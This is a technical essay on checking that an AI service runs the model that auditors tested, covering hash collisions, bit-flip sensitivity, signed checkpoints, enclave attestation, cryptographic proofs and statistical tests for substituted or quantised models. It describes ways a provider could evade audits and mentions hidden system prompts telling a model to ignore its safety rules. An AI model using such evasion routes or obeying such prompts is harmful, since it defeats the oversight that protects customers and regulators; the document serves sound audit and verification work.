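Henson (2003), in *An Analysis of Compare-by-hash*, questioned whether a program should treat two blocks as identical just because their hashes match. Defenders of the practice argued that an accidental match was far less likely than a hardware error, but Henson thought this comparison made the practice look safer than it was.

Black (2006), in *Compare-by-Hash*, answered each of Henson's objections, including the argument that the usual collision odds apply only to random data, which most files are not. Black correctly pointed out that cryptographers design hash functions to give unrelated digests even to very similar inputs, and that researchers had tested the best functions for this property. Without it, hash comparison would have a serious problem with checkpoints, whose weights follow strong patterns and whose versions may differ by a single bit.

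Henson also expected any popular hash function to fail within a few years of its introduction. Black thought this was exaggerated and replied that the danger depends on whether the threat is chance or an intelligent attacker. Black considered even MD4 safe against accidental matches, although by then people could find different inputs with the same MD4 hash by hand.

Rsync's developers had relied on the same distinction. In April 2002, one of them told a worried user that "we're not contending against an intelligent adversary here, only random chance" (Pool, 2002, *Non-determinism*). Pool conceded that the way rsync used MD4 might make it weaker than the calculations suggested. Reed's repeated transfers six months later were a harmless example.

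Henson has mostly been proved right about attackers. By 2006 researchers could find two inputs with the same MD5 digest in minutes on a home computer, and they had made pairs of different Linux programs with matching digests. Black estimated that doing the same for SHA-1 would cost about $80 million and take two years, and suggested SHA-256 to anyone who feared an attacker with that much money and time. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first two inputs with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017. Anvin (2005), in *Val Henson's critique of hash-based content storage systems*, harshly criticized Henson's grasp of probability but accepted one of Henson's criticisms, that nobody knows how long a given hash function will stay secure.

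Henson, now Valerie Aurora, later advised that a project should have a plan to move to a new hash function every few years if malicious users can supply the data. Aurora puts the file-sharing system BitTorrent in this category but not rsync, whose users normally control both machines.

Checking a provider that might cheat is more like checking a BitTorrent download. Unlike an outsider, the provider also produces the file that the auditor hashes, so it could in principle prepare two versions together that share a digest. Finding any two inputs with the same digest is much easier than matching the digest of a file that someone else has already fixed. When Black wrote, researchers could find such pairs for MD5, but nobody had published a way to match a fixed file's digest. MD4, MD5, SHA-1 and the non-cryptographic xxHash are therefore poor choices for an audit, even though rsync offers them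 and they catch accidental damage well.

An auditor can record two digests from hash functions of different design, such as SHA-256 and BLAKE3, in case one function fails. If the auditor will lose access to the weights after the audit, they have to record both digests during it, since a new digest cannot be calculated from an old one.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement does not name any hash function or other affected algorithm, so it is not evidence for or against the security of SHA-256.

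### Why 99.9% of blocks is not enough

Suppose someone changes one of a model's 7 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the checkpoint takes up 14 GB, or about 3.4 million blocks of 4 KB. Only one block differs, so 99.99997% of the blocks match, and a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly miss the change. A verifier who accepted any model with at least 99.9% of its blocks unchanged would accept this one.

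A tiny change to a model's weights can cause a large change in its behaviour. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight, which they call a "super weight", raised a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduced its scores on multiple-choice tests to the level of guessing. Perplexity indicates how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. According to Apple, where most of the researchers worked, Llama-7B has just one such weight and cannot produce meaningful text without it.

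Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* by zeroing the few weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for each model. In the open model OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, and accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 73.3% to 60.5%. The smaller OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 60.65% to 27.0%, close to the 25% or so expected from guessing. Perplexity also rose greatly in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

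Subramanian and colleagues removed weights from five other models with no measurable effect, so most small changes, even to weights that look important, may do nothing. These models could still have critical weights, because the researchers had picked the weights to remove in a different way.

A change can be smaller than a single weight, since each weight consists of several bits. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, flipped one bit in each of several models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families and brought their accuracy below the level of guessing on two tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. This worked with both BF16 and 8-bit quantised weights. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a program that only looked for implausible values would have missed it.

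*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much models vary. The researchers ran 320 tests on each of three models, flipping one bit each time and then restoring it. They measured accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Before any flip, the models' perplexities were between 8 and 14.

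| Model | Accuracy before any flip | Tests in which accuracy fell by less than a tenth, or not at all | Tests in which accuracy fell by half or more | Tests in which perplexity was 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1% | 235 | 2 | 69 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 197 | 120 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 315 | 3 | 3 |

The fourth column understates how fragile Llama-2-7B is. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, which is only 47% below the model's normal score, so even a complete loss of ability would not count as a fall by half. Judging by perplexity, one flipped bit ruined its predictions in more than a fifth of the tests. Gemma-2-2B was far less fragile. These counts do not measure the risk from random damage, because the researchers chose bits that were likely to matter.

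At least 14 of the flips in Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy by less than a tenth but changed the model's behaviour considerably, so that it repeated the same answer for more than half of the questions.

Random damage is usually much milder. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) randomly flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits of the main weights of OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, which is roughly 200,000 bits per trial. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them. In some of these failed trials, a single flipped bit was enough to cause the collapse. The number of changed bits was about the same in the harmless and disastrous trials, so a verifier could not have distinguished them by counting changed bits.

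Most of these experiments broke the model, and customers would soon notice the nonsense it produced. An auditor has more reason to worry about a model that still works but behaves differently. Subramanian and colleagues also trained just 4,096 of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights, and its accuracy on the science questions rose from 60.65% to 64.18%. If saved in the original BF16 layout, the trained model would match the original in at least 99.3% of its 4 KB blocks. In another experiment, they trained an adapter with 2.1 million weights, 0.16% as many as the model has, and accuracy rose to about 67%. If a provider stores such an adapter separately from the original checkpoint, every block of the checkpoint still matches.

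These studies rule out using the share of matching blocks to measure how similarly two models behave. However, better answers to science questions are not a safety problem, and none of the studies tested whether such a small change could remove a model's safeguards. The share of matching blocks can also understate similarity, because a harmless conversion from BF16 to F32 leaves practically no blocks matching.

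No threshold below 100% solves this problem. If the digests differ, a verifier can still use block or tensor hashes to find the differences and ask the provider to explain each one. If any weight has changed, the verifier cannot assume that the audit's findings still hold, so someone has to test the altered model.

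## Systems in use that tie a served model to a published hash

A provider could keep a copy of the audited checkpoint on one disk and answer customers from a cheaper, quantised copy. If a verifier asked for a digest, the provider would hash the audited copy, and the digest would match. Rsync's block checksums, the Merkle root and the reply to any fresh challenge would also match, because they all depend only on a file that the provider has. For a 554 GB model, the provider would need 554 GB of extra storage, which costs very little compared with the processors that run the model.

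Some enclave-based systems can link an audit result to the weights a server loads, and even to a single answer. Comparing files cannot do this, however much data the two sides exchange, and neither can digital signatures on model files.

### Signed checkpoints

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A digest identifies a file, and a signature on the digest also shows who vouches for the file.

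The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a format for signing models. The signing program hashes every file in a checkpoint, lists the file names and digests, and signs the list. It saves the signed list as a separate file, so the checkpoint doesn't change. Someone who downloads the model hashes the files again, compares the digests with the list and checks the signature. One signature can cover dozens of weight files and the tokenizer settings. NVIDIA uses the format for models in its online catalogue, and IBM uses it for its Granite models.

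Google helped develop the signing software and connected it to Sigstore, a service developers use to sign code. Sigstore records the details of each signature in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or remove old ones. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) traces Sigstore to the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds and recommends similar protection for models because attackers have already used model-sharing sites to spread malware.

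An auditor could sign such a list for the audited checkpoint. Customers would then know which files the audit covered, and the log would show whether the auditor or provider later replaced the list. But the signature proves only where the files came from and that they were intact when checked, not which model the provider then serves.

### What an enclave can attest

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. When the enclave starts, the processor also hashes the enclave's initial software and settings. This hash is called the measurement. The processor can then sign a report containing the measurement, using a key protected by the hardware.

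Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks that a verifier makes on such a report:

1. The signature leads back to the processor manufacturer's certificate.
2. The measurement equals that of software the verifier has approved.
3. The report includes the fresh challenge that the verifier sent.

The measurement covers only what the enclave started with, and a server normally reads its weights from disk afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the enclave program as a general loader that can run many models, so a report on that program does not identify the weights. Settings loaded after the measurement can also cause problems, and were among the 28 issues that the security company Trail of Bits found when it reviewed WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service (*What we learned about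 TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

The measured program can hash the weights as it starts. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, tested this in a system that lets several parties run a language model on data they keep secret from each other. The enclave computes a SHA-256 digest of the weights and signs it together with the verifier's challenge. The verifier then compares the digest with the expected one.

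Hashing took 58 seconds for Ministral-8B, 59 for OLMo-2-7B and 65 for Gemma-2-9B. If the weights are two bytes each, the hashing speed was less than 0.3 GB per second, and a 554 GB model would take more than half an hour at that rate. Faster hashing software could make this time much shorter. The enclave hashes the weights only once and reuses the digest for every answer.

Duddu and He's system also signs a record linking each answer to the model, the system prompt and the input. In one set of tests, these records added 0.07–0.13% to the running time when the hardware signed each one. That fell to 0.003–0.005% when the hardware certified a key created inside the enclave once, and the enclave used that key to sign the records. Duddu and He built the system for private computation, but a regulator could use the same records for audits.

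*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar check. Its main purpose is to record any customer data that leaves the enclave, but its measured software also contains the digests of the weight files and checks the files against them at start-up.

An enclave's evidence can cover more than the weights. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's confidential inference service on its Azure cloud has a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Changing the system prompt would then make the check fail.

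### Modelwrap: checking every read from disk

Instead of hashing the whole checkpoint at start-up, Tinfoil checks each piece when the server reads it. Its open-source program, Modelwrap, prepares the model in advance:

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a standard order.
2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image. Anyone who repeats these steps with the same files should get an identical image.
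3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image's 4 KB blocks and publishes the root.
4. Tinfoil writes the root into a configuration file, which also specifies the server software, and publishes the file.
5. Tinfoil puts the configuration file's SHA-256 digest into the command that starts the enclave's operating system. The processor includes this command in its measurement.

When the enclave starts, it compares the configuration file with the digest in the start-up command. It then opens the disk image through dm-verity, a part of Linux that checks data against a Merkle tree. Each time the server reads a block, dm-verity hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If the hashes do not match, the read fails. The server software needs no changes. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect tampering with their system files.

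The measurement therefore commits the enclave to particular weights before it has read any of them.

Before sending a customer's request, Tinfoil's client software verifies the processor's signature and compares the measurement with the one Tinfoil recorded in Sigstore's log, according to Tinfoil's documentation. It also confirms that the key protecting the connection belongs to the enclave in the report. Without that last check, a provider could pass on a genuine report from one machine while a different model answered from another.

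To use this in an audit, an auditor would run Modelwrap on the audited checkpoint and publish the root. The SHA-256 digests on a Hugging Face page would not be enough by themselves, because the root is computed from the packed disk image. For a public model, anyone can download the files and calculate the root.

### What Modelwrap costs and leaves unchecked

Tinfoil took 5 seconds to build the image for Gemma 3 270M, 4 minutes 5 seconds for GPT-OSS-120B and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554 GB Kimi K2. It has to do this only once per model version.

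The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, or roughly 4.4 GB for Kimi K2. Nearly all of that is the bottom level, which has one 32-byte digest for every 4,096 bytes of data, because dm-verity joins 128 digests at a time. A tree that joined digests in pairs would need about twice as much space.

Verification made loading the model take about 80% longer when the server had to read every block from a fast disk. Tinfoil expected a newer version of Linux to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. A server usually loads its model once and then runs for a long time, so the delay matters little unless the provider restarts servers often.

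dm-verity has no role once the weights are in the GPU's memory, so it doesn't slow down the answers, but it cannot detect a change to the loaded weights. For that, the customer relies on the GPU's own protection and on the measured software. The enclave checks at start-up that each NVIDIA GPU is running in its protected mode, and stops if one is not. To rule out a conversion to lower precision after loading, a verifier would have to examine the software and settings named in the configuration file.

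Tinfoil's method also works for private weights. The owner builds the image, and customers see the same root hash for as long as the weights stay the same. They can detect a substitution without learning anything about the model. However, because customers don't have the weights, the root hash shows them only that the model has not changed. An auditor must confirm that the hash is that of the audited model.

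### Running the audit inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the audit itself produce this link. The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and the program that scores the answers. Neither side sees the other's material. The enclave hashes everything it receives, runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes to the result. It then publishes the statement in a transparency log.

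When the provider later starts its public service, a second enclave downloads the statement and hashes the model it was given. If the digest differs from the audited one, the enclave stops. Otherwise, it can sign a record for each answer that identifies the model, prompt, answer and audit result. A customer who received a harmful answer could show this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

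Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which did not give them access to a GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They compared it with the same quantised model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark. A token is a word or part of a word.

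| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors. By their own prices, it cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. They put this second ratio at 21.7, but that figure compares ordinary processors with the GPU. The enclave was also very slow, and would have needed about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens. Most of this penalty came from the lack of a GPU. With four cores each, the enclave ran only 10% slower than an ordinary machine, but it had to run on a larger, more expensive machine.

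In the design's optional step for quantised models, an enclave receives the full model, quantises it and signs a statement linking the two digests. Rsync cannot connect a quantised model to its original, but this statement lets a verifier do so without having either file.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest using this step in reverse, with the auditor testing the quantised model and the provider serving the full one. This is riskier because the statement proves only that one file came from the other, not that the two models behave alike. In the prototype, the quantised model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, although the two set-ups also allowed different amounts of text.

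### Trials with larger models

Enclaves that include GPUs have since made much larger tests practical. In June 2026 Tinfoil reported that Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, had run a trial on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. Pour Demain wanted to let auditors examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers, without letting them copy its weights. It recorded these calculations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

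*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a slowdown of 33–38% with the enclave and recording tool together. In the detailed results, GLM-5.1 slowed by 33.4%, and the upper figure, 38.3%, seems to come from another model. Without the recording tool, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7%.

The difference comes from how the main processor controls the GPU. Normally, the processor saves the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and replays them with one command. The recording tool does not work with these replays, so the processor has to send each instruction separately over an encrypted connection, which adds a small delay every time. In the tests on the other model, giving up the replays made a step take about 3.5 times as long even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version of the tool could keep the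 replays for most of the model.

The trial showed that an enclave could hold a very large model and give auditors deep access to it. It did not compare the audited weights with those used by a public service.

Google went further in one respect by letting outsiders test one of its closed models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on 27 August that evaluators had tested a Gemini model in an enclave on Google's cloud without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the tests, had tried a similar arrangement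 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, but with GPT-2, an old public model.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises the pilot's technical report, which gives a computing overhead below 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, because rebuilding the model entirely from open-source parts would have been too much work. Nobody outside Google could fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation reports.

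Isaac and colleagues did not mention publishing a digest or comparing the tested model with the one that Gemini's customers use. The pilot protected the test questions and the weights, but it did not establish whether the public gets the model that the evaluators tested.

### Matching the two digests without seeing the weights

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes how a verifier could make that comparison for a private model:

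1. During the audit, an enclave hashes the weights, runs the agreed tests and signs a certificate with the digest and the results.
2. When the public service starts, its server hashes the weights it loads and includes the digest in its own signed report.
3. The verifier checks both signatures, and checks that both measurements belong to software whose code is public.
4. The verifier compares the two digests.

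If the two digests match, the service has loaded the weights that produced those test scores. The verifier has seen the digests, a test description and the scores, but none of the weights. A large model's digest reveals nothing useful about them, because nobody could guess billions of weights and hash each guess.

The code must be public because a digest in a signed report is trustworthy only if the program that calculated it hashed the weights the server uses. A secret program could return the expected digest without hashing those weights, and the hardware would still sign it. The program that calculates the digest must also hash the same files in the same way as the program that produced the published hash.

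Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python code in an enclave and produces the certificate. Imamura has only sketched the version for language models, giving a score for resisting malicious instructions as an example of what an audit could certify. But all the parts of that version exist separately, and Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was already close to it.

A provider could run many audits and publish only the best result. To address this, Imamura says customers or regulators should specify which tests they require, rather than accept whatever certificates a provider chooses to show.

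### Who has to be trusted

With an enclave, the verifier has to trust the maker of the processor instead of the provider's statements. If the maker's signing keys leak, or the processor's design has a flaw, someone could forge a report. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon supplied both the computers and the enclave technology, so a customer had to trust Amazon for both. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each customer can choose which report to believe. But a flaw in any of those enclaves could then expose the model's secret weights.

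Researchers have published physical attacks that let someone with access to a machine forge its attestation reports. Imamura therefore recommends running audits on machines that belong to a neutral party, such as a cloud company. This is good advice for an audit, which may take a few days, but it is harder to follow for the service the public uses. Some of the largest AI developers own the data centres where their models run, so the company with a reason to cheat also has the physical access these attacks require.

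A purely mathematical proof would avoid this dependence on hardware. In April 2026 Bicakci still considered such proofs to need far too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), published in November, aims to provide them for commercial services. The provider publishes a model identifier that commits it to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. It then supplies an answer with a proof that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. The proof is meant to conceal the weights and the number of layers.

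Such a proof shows that the provider has a record of a calculation that fits the published identifier and produces the answer, but not which machine did the work. A provider could answer with a model that needs less computation and try to construct a suitable record afterwards, but this would take at least as much computation as running the proper model, so it would save nothing. The proof also tolerates a small share of deviations, up to a public limit, to allow for rounding differences between processors.

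### Servers the verifier never sees

An attestation report describes one machine. A provider with hundreds of servers could install enclaves on a few of them and show only those to the auditor. A customer can avoid this problem by using software that checks the attestation report of the server it connects to before sending any data.

Tinfoil's customers connect to a router, which runs in its own enclave and forwards each request to a model server. The router checks each server's attestation before using the server and periodically afterward. It publishes a list of the servers it has accepted, with their expected measurements, and a list of those that failed. Each answer comes with the name of the server that produced it. Customers often cannot contact the model servers directly, but they can inspect the router's public code and check that the router is running that code.

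An auditor would still have to watch for new releases. The router accepts servers that match the latest release for a model, so a release with different weights would pass its checks. Tinfoil would have to record that release in the public log, so the change could not stay secret. But a customer who wanted the audited weights would have to compare the root in the new release with the one from the audit.

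A regulator cannot tell from its own connection what other users receive, and no set of valid reports can prove that a provider has no other servers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a much broader system in which developers would have to give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint, such as a digest, without revealing the weights. They would also need approval before using a model, even internally. The regulator would then have a complete list of permitted digests but would still need a way to find unreported servers.

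### Frequent updates

An update that fixes a safety problem causes the same hash mismatch as a secret substitution of another model. The verifier can tell them apart only if the provider announces the update and someone audits the new version.

Once the auditor and provider have agreed on an automated test program, an enclave can rerun it on each new checkpoint and issue a new certificate. Even the slow prototype by Schnabl and colleagues cost only $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. Audits that need weeks of expert work cannot keep pace so easily, so a regulator would have to decide how long a provider may serve a new version before the experts have finished.

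Changes to the server software alter the enclave's measurement even when the weights stay the same, so the verifier needs an up-to-date list of acceptable software. Keeping the digest of the weights separate from the measurement of the software, as Imamura does, lets the verifier see which has changed.

Old certificates can also become invalid without any change by the provider, if the processor maker finds a serious flaw and withdraws its approval of the firmware that was running when they were issued. The auditor then has to repeat the audit on a repaired machine, which requires the provider's cooperation again if the model is private.

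### Closed models from the leading laboratories

As of early December 2026, no leading AI laboratory appears to publish hashes of its closed models' weights. Most disclose little about those models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, no points for basic information such as a model's size and components.

The laboratories use or study enclaves mainly to protect customers' data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system for detecting misuse across several conversations without revealing their contents to OpenAI's staff. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali called the use of attestation and similar tools for safety "an open area of exploration". For its private Gemini service, Google relied at first on an outside auditor's review of the design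 and planned to add more attestation later. Neither company promises customers a particular set of weights as part of these projects.

A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *Safety cases we can check together*, would put a hash in the name of every deployed version of a model. The developer would later give the matching model to an independent party, to be revealed on a fixed schedule, perhaps once public models were just as capable. Anyone could then hash it and check the developer's earlier claim. This would discourage false statements, but a customer might have to wait years to discover one.

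Secrecy is not a strong reason to withhold a digest. The OpenSSF format would reveal how many files a checkpoint has, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that laboratories may consider even the size of the weights sensitive. A single Merkle root is 32 bytes for a model of any size and reveals neither. But it would let customers see each time the provider changed the weights, including changes the provider had not planned to announce.

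## Experiments that test the model's answers instead of its file

A customer whose provider publishes neither a digest nor an attestation report can still send prompts and study the replies. These tests are useful even when a digest exists, because a matching file does not show which weights answered a request. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 defences for AI services. Only the provider can install 30 of them, including every defence that relies on cryptography or secure hardware. Of the defences meant to catch a provider serving a different model from the one it sells, customers can use only one on their own, and it works by comparing answers.

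### Why hashing the answers does not work

Hashing the answers has the same problem as the exact text comparison that Cai and colleagues tried. Even at temperature zero, when a model always picks its most probable token, identical weights can produce different text, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding.

Between 256 and 512, for example, BF16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs usually add at higher precision, which reduces the differences but does not remove them.

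The order of the additions depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen-3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Rounding differences also defeat hashing of the model's internal numbers, because a change in the last bit of one number produces a new digest.

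Thinking Machines Lab, the company that ran this test, also showed that GPU software can produce results that don't depend on the server's load. If the provider and verifier both used such software on the same type of GPU, they could compare hashes of answers. But Karvonen and colleagues expect hardware and software to remain varied, so a verifier has to judge whether a difference is too large to come from rounding.

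### Comparing two sets of answers

In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed model equality testing, which compares many answers statistically. The provider only has to answer prompts. The verifier sends each prompt to the service several times, collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and calculates how far apart the two sets are. Cai and colleagues use this formula:

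MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the service, y and y′ are two from the trusted copy, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

Suppose the service always answers "yes sir", while the trusted copy answers "yes sir" half the time and "yes madam" otherwise. Two answers from the service always agree in both positions, so the first average is 2. Two answers from the copy agree in both positions half the time and in one position otherwise, so their average is 1.5. Pairs with one answer from each also average 1.5. The result is 2 + 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.5. If the service behaved exactly like the copy, the result would be 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.

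With a limited number of answers, chance alone can push the result above zero. The verifier therefore shuffles the answers between the two sets many times, recalculates the result each time, and reports a difference only if the original result exceeds about 95% of the shuffled ones.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. According to Zhou and colleagues, model equality testing had a median power of 77.4% across a range of alterations, with an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin also used it in mid-2024 to test 31 endpoints for four Llama models, where an endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

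Such a difference does not prove that the weights differ. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) checked Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service using a version of the test that compares characters, and it flagged the service in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one place. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

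The test is also weak at detecting mild quantisation. Cai and colleagues tried it on models quantised to 8 bits per weight. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised version. Its power was higher for larger models, but when only one answer in five came from the quantised version, it fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

Other text-only methods did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, but the classifiers recognised the quantised versions only 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of classifier is right about 98% of the time when telling different models apart. Benchmarks hardly helped either, since quantising Llama-3-70B to 8 bits lowered its MMLU score only from 78.17% to 77.84%.

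Token probabilities reveal much more than text, but the provider has to supply them. In March 2025, four of the 11 services examined by Cai and colleagues supplied none, and the others supplied them for at most the 20 most likely tokens.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model. Zhou and colleagues note that outsiders can therefore only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones to see whether it has changed. An auditor could make this comparison more useful by saving several answers to each prompt during the audit and comparing the public service's answers with those.

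### Asking each prompt only once

Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual, and a provider that noticed the test could treat those requests differently. The test designed by Zhu and colleagues sends each prompt once and takes its prompts from real conversations. It has five steps:

1. The verifier sends 100 prompts to the service and gets one answer to each.
2. The verifier's own copy of the model produces 100 answers to each prompt.
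3. The copy scores every answer by how far down its list of likely next tokens each token stood. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
4. For each prompt, the verifier works out what fraction of the local answers scored lower than the service's answer.
5. A standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, checks whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local answers, so the fractions should be evenly spread between 0 and 1. The verifier breaks ties at random. For example, if 40 of 100 local answers score lower and 10 score the same, it picks a random fraction between 0.40 and 0.50.

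Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute model from none to all, and averaged their test's power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and one that reported a substitution at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The table compares their test with model equality testing, each using 100 answers from the service.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
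|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests often caught 4-bit quantisation, but they did little better than chance on 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, and the rank-based test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 on them.

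Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on just 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank-based test detected the change within the first pass through the examples. This matters for audits because a short fine-tune can affect a model's safety while leaving most of its abilities the same. However, the test samples answers to ordinary prompts, and the training had changed those answers.

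The test flagged Llama-3.2-3B from two commercial providers, in 96% of trials for Nebius and 99% for Novita. It flagged the same model on a different type of GPU in only 9% of trials. The providers' answers clearly differed from the reference, but the test cannot show whether the weights, the settings or the software caused the difference.

### Catching a provider that swaps only some requests

Honest providers use different temperatures and repetition penalties and add their own system prompts, often without saying so. A verifier who allows for these variations may miss a provider that sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems, based on the idea that a setting shifts all of a provider's answers in a similar way, while a substitute model adds individual answers that look odd whatever the setting.

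The verifier needs a copy of the advertised model but only ordinary text from the provider. The copy calculates how surprising it finds each token. A token's surprise, s, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave it. The copy also knows the surprise it should expect on average, H, and the variance, σ². Each answer gets the score

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where the sums run over all the tokens in the answer. If the total surprise is 50, the expected total is 38 and the variances add up to 9, then z = 12/3 = 4. An answer from the advertised model should usually score near zero.

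The verifier next looks for the single temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit for this count, the verifier runs its own copy under 16 to 19 reasonable configurations and takes the highest limit that any of them requires. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test flags a provider if more than 7 of 200 answers score above 3.

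Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers from real services. For each of the 26 ordinary, apparently honest endpoints, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The next table shows the test's power to detect a substitute model when it receives a tenth of 200 requests. Short answers have at most 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
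|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
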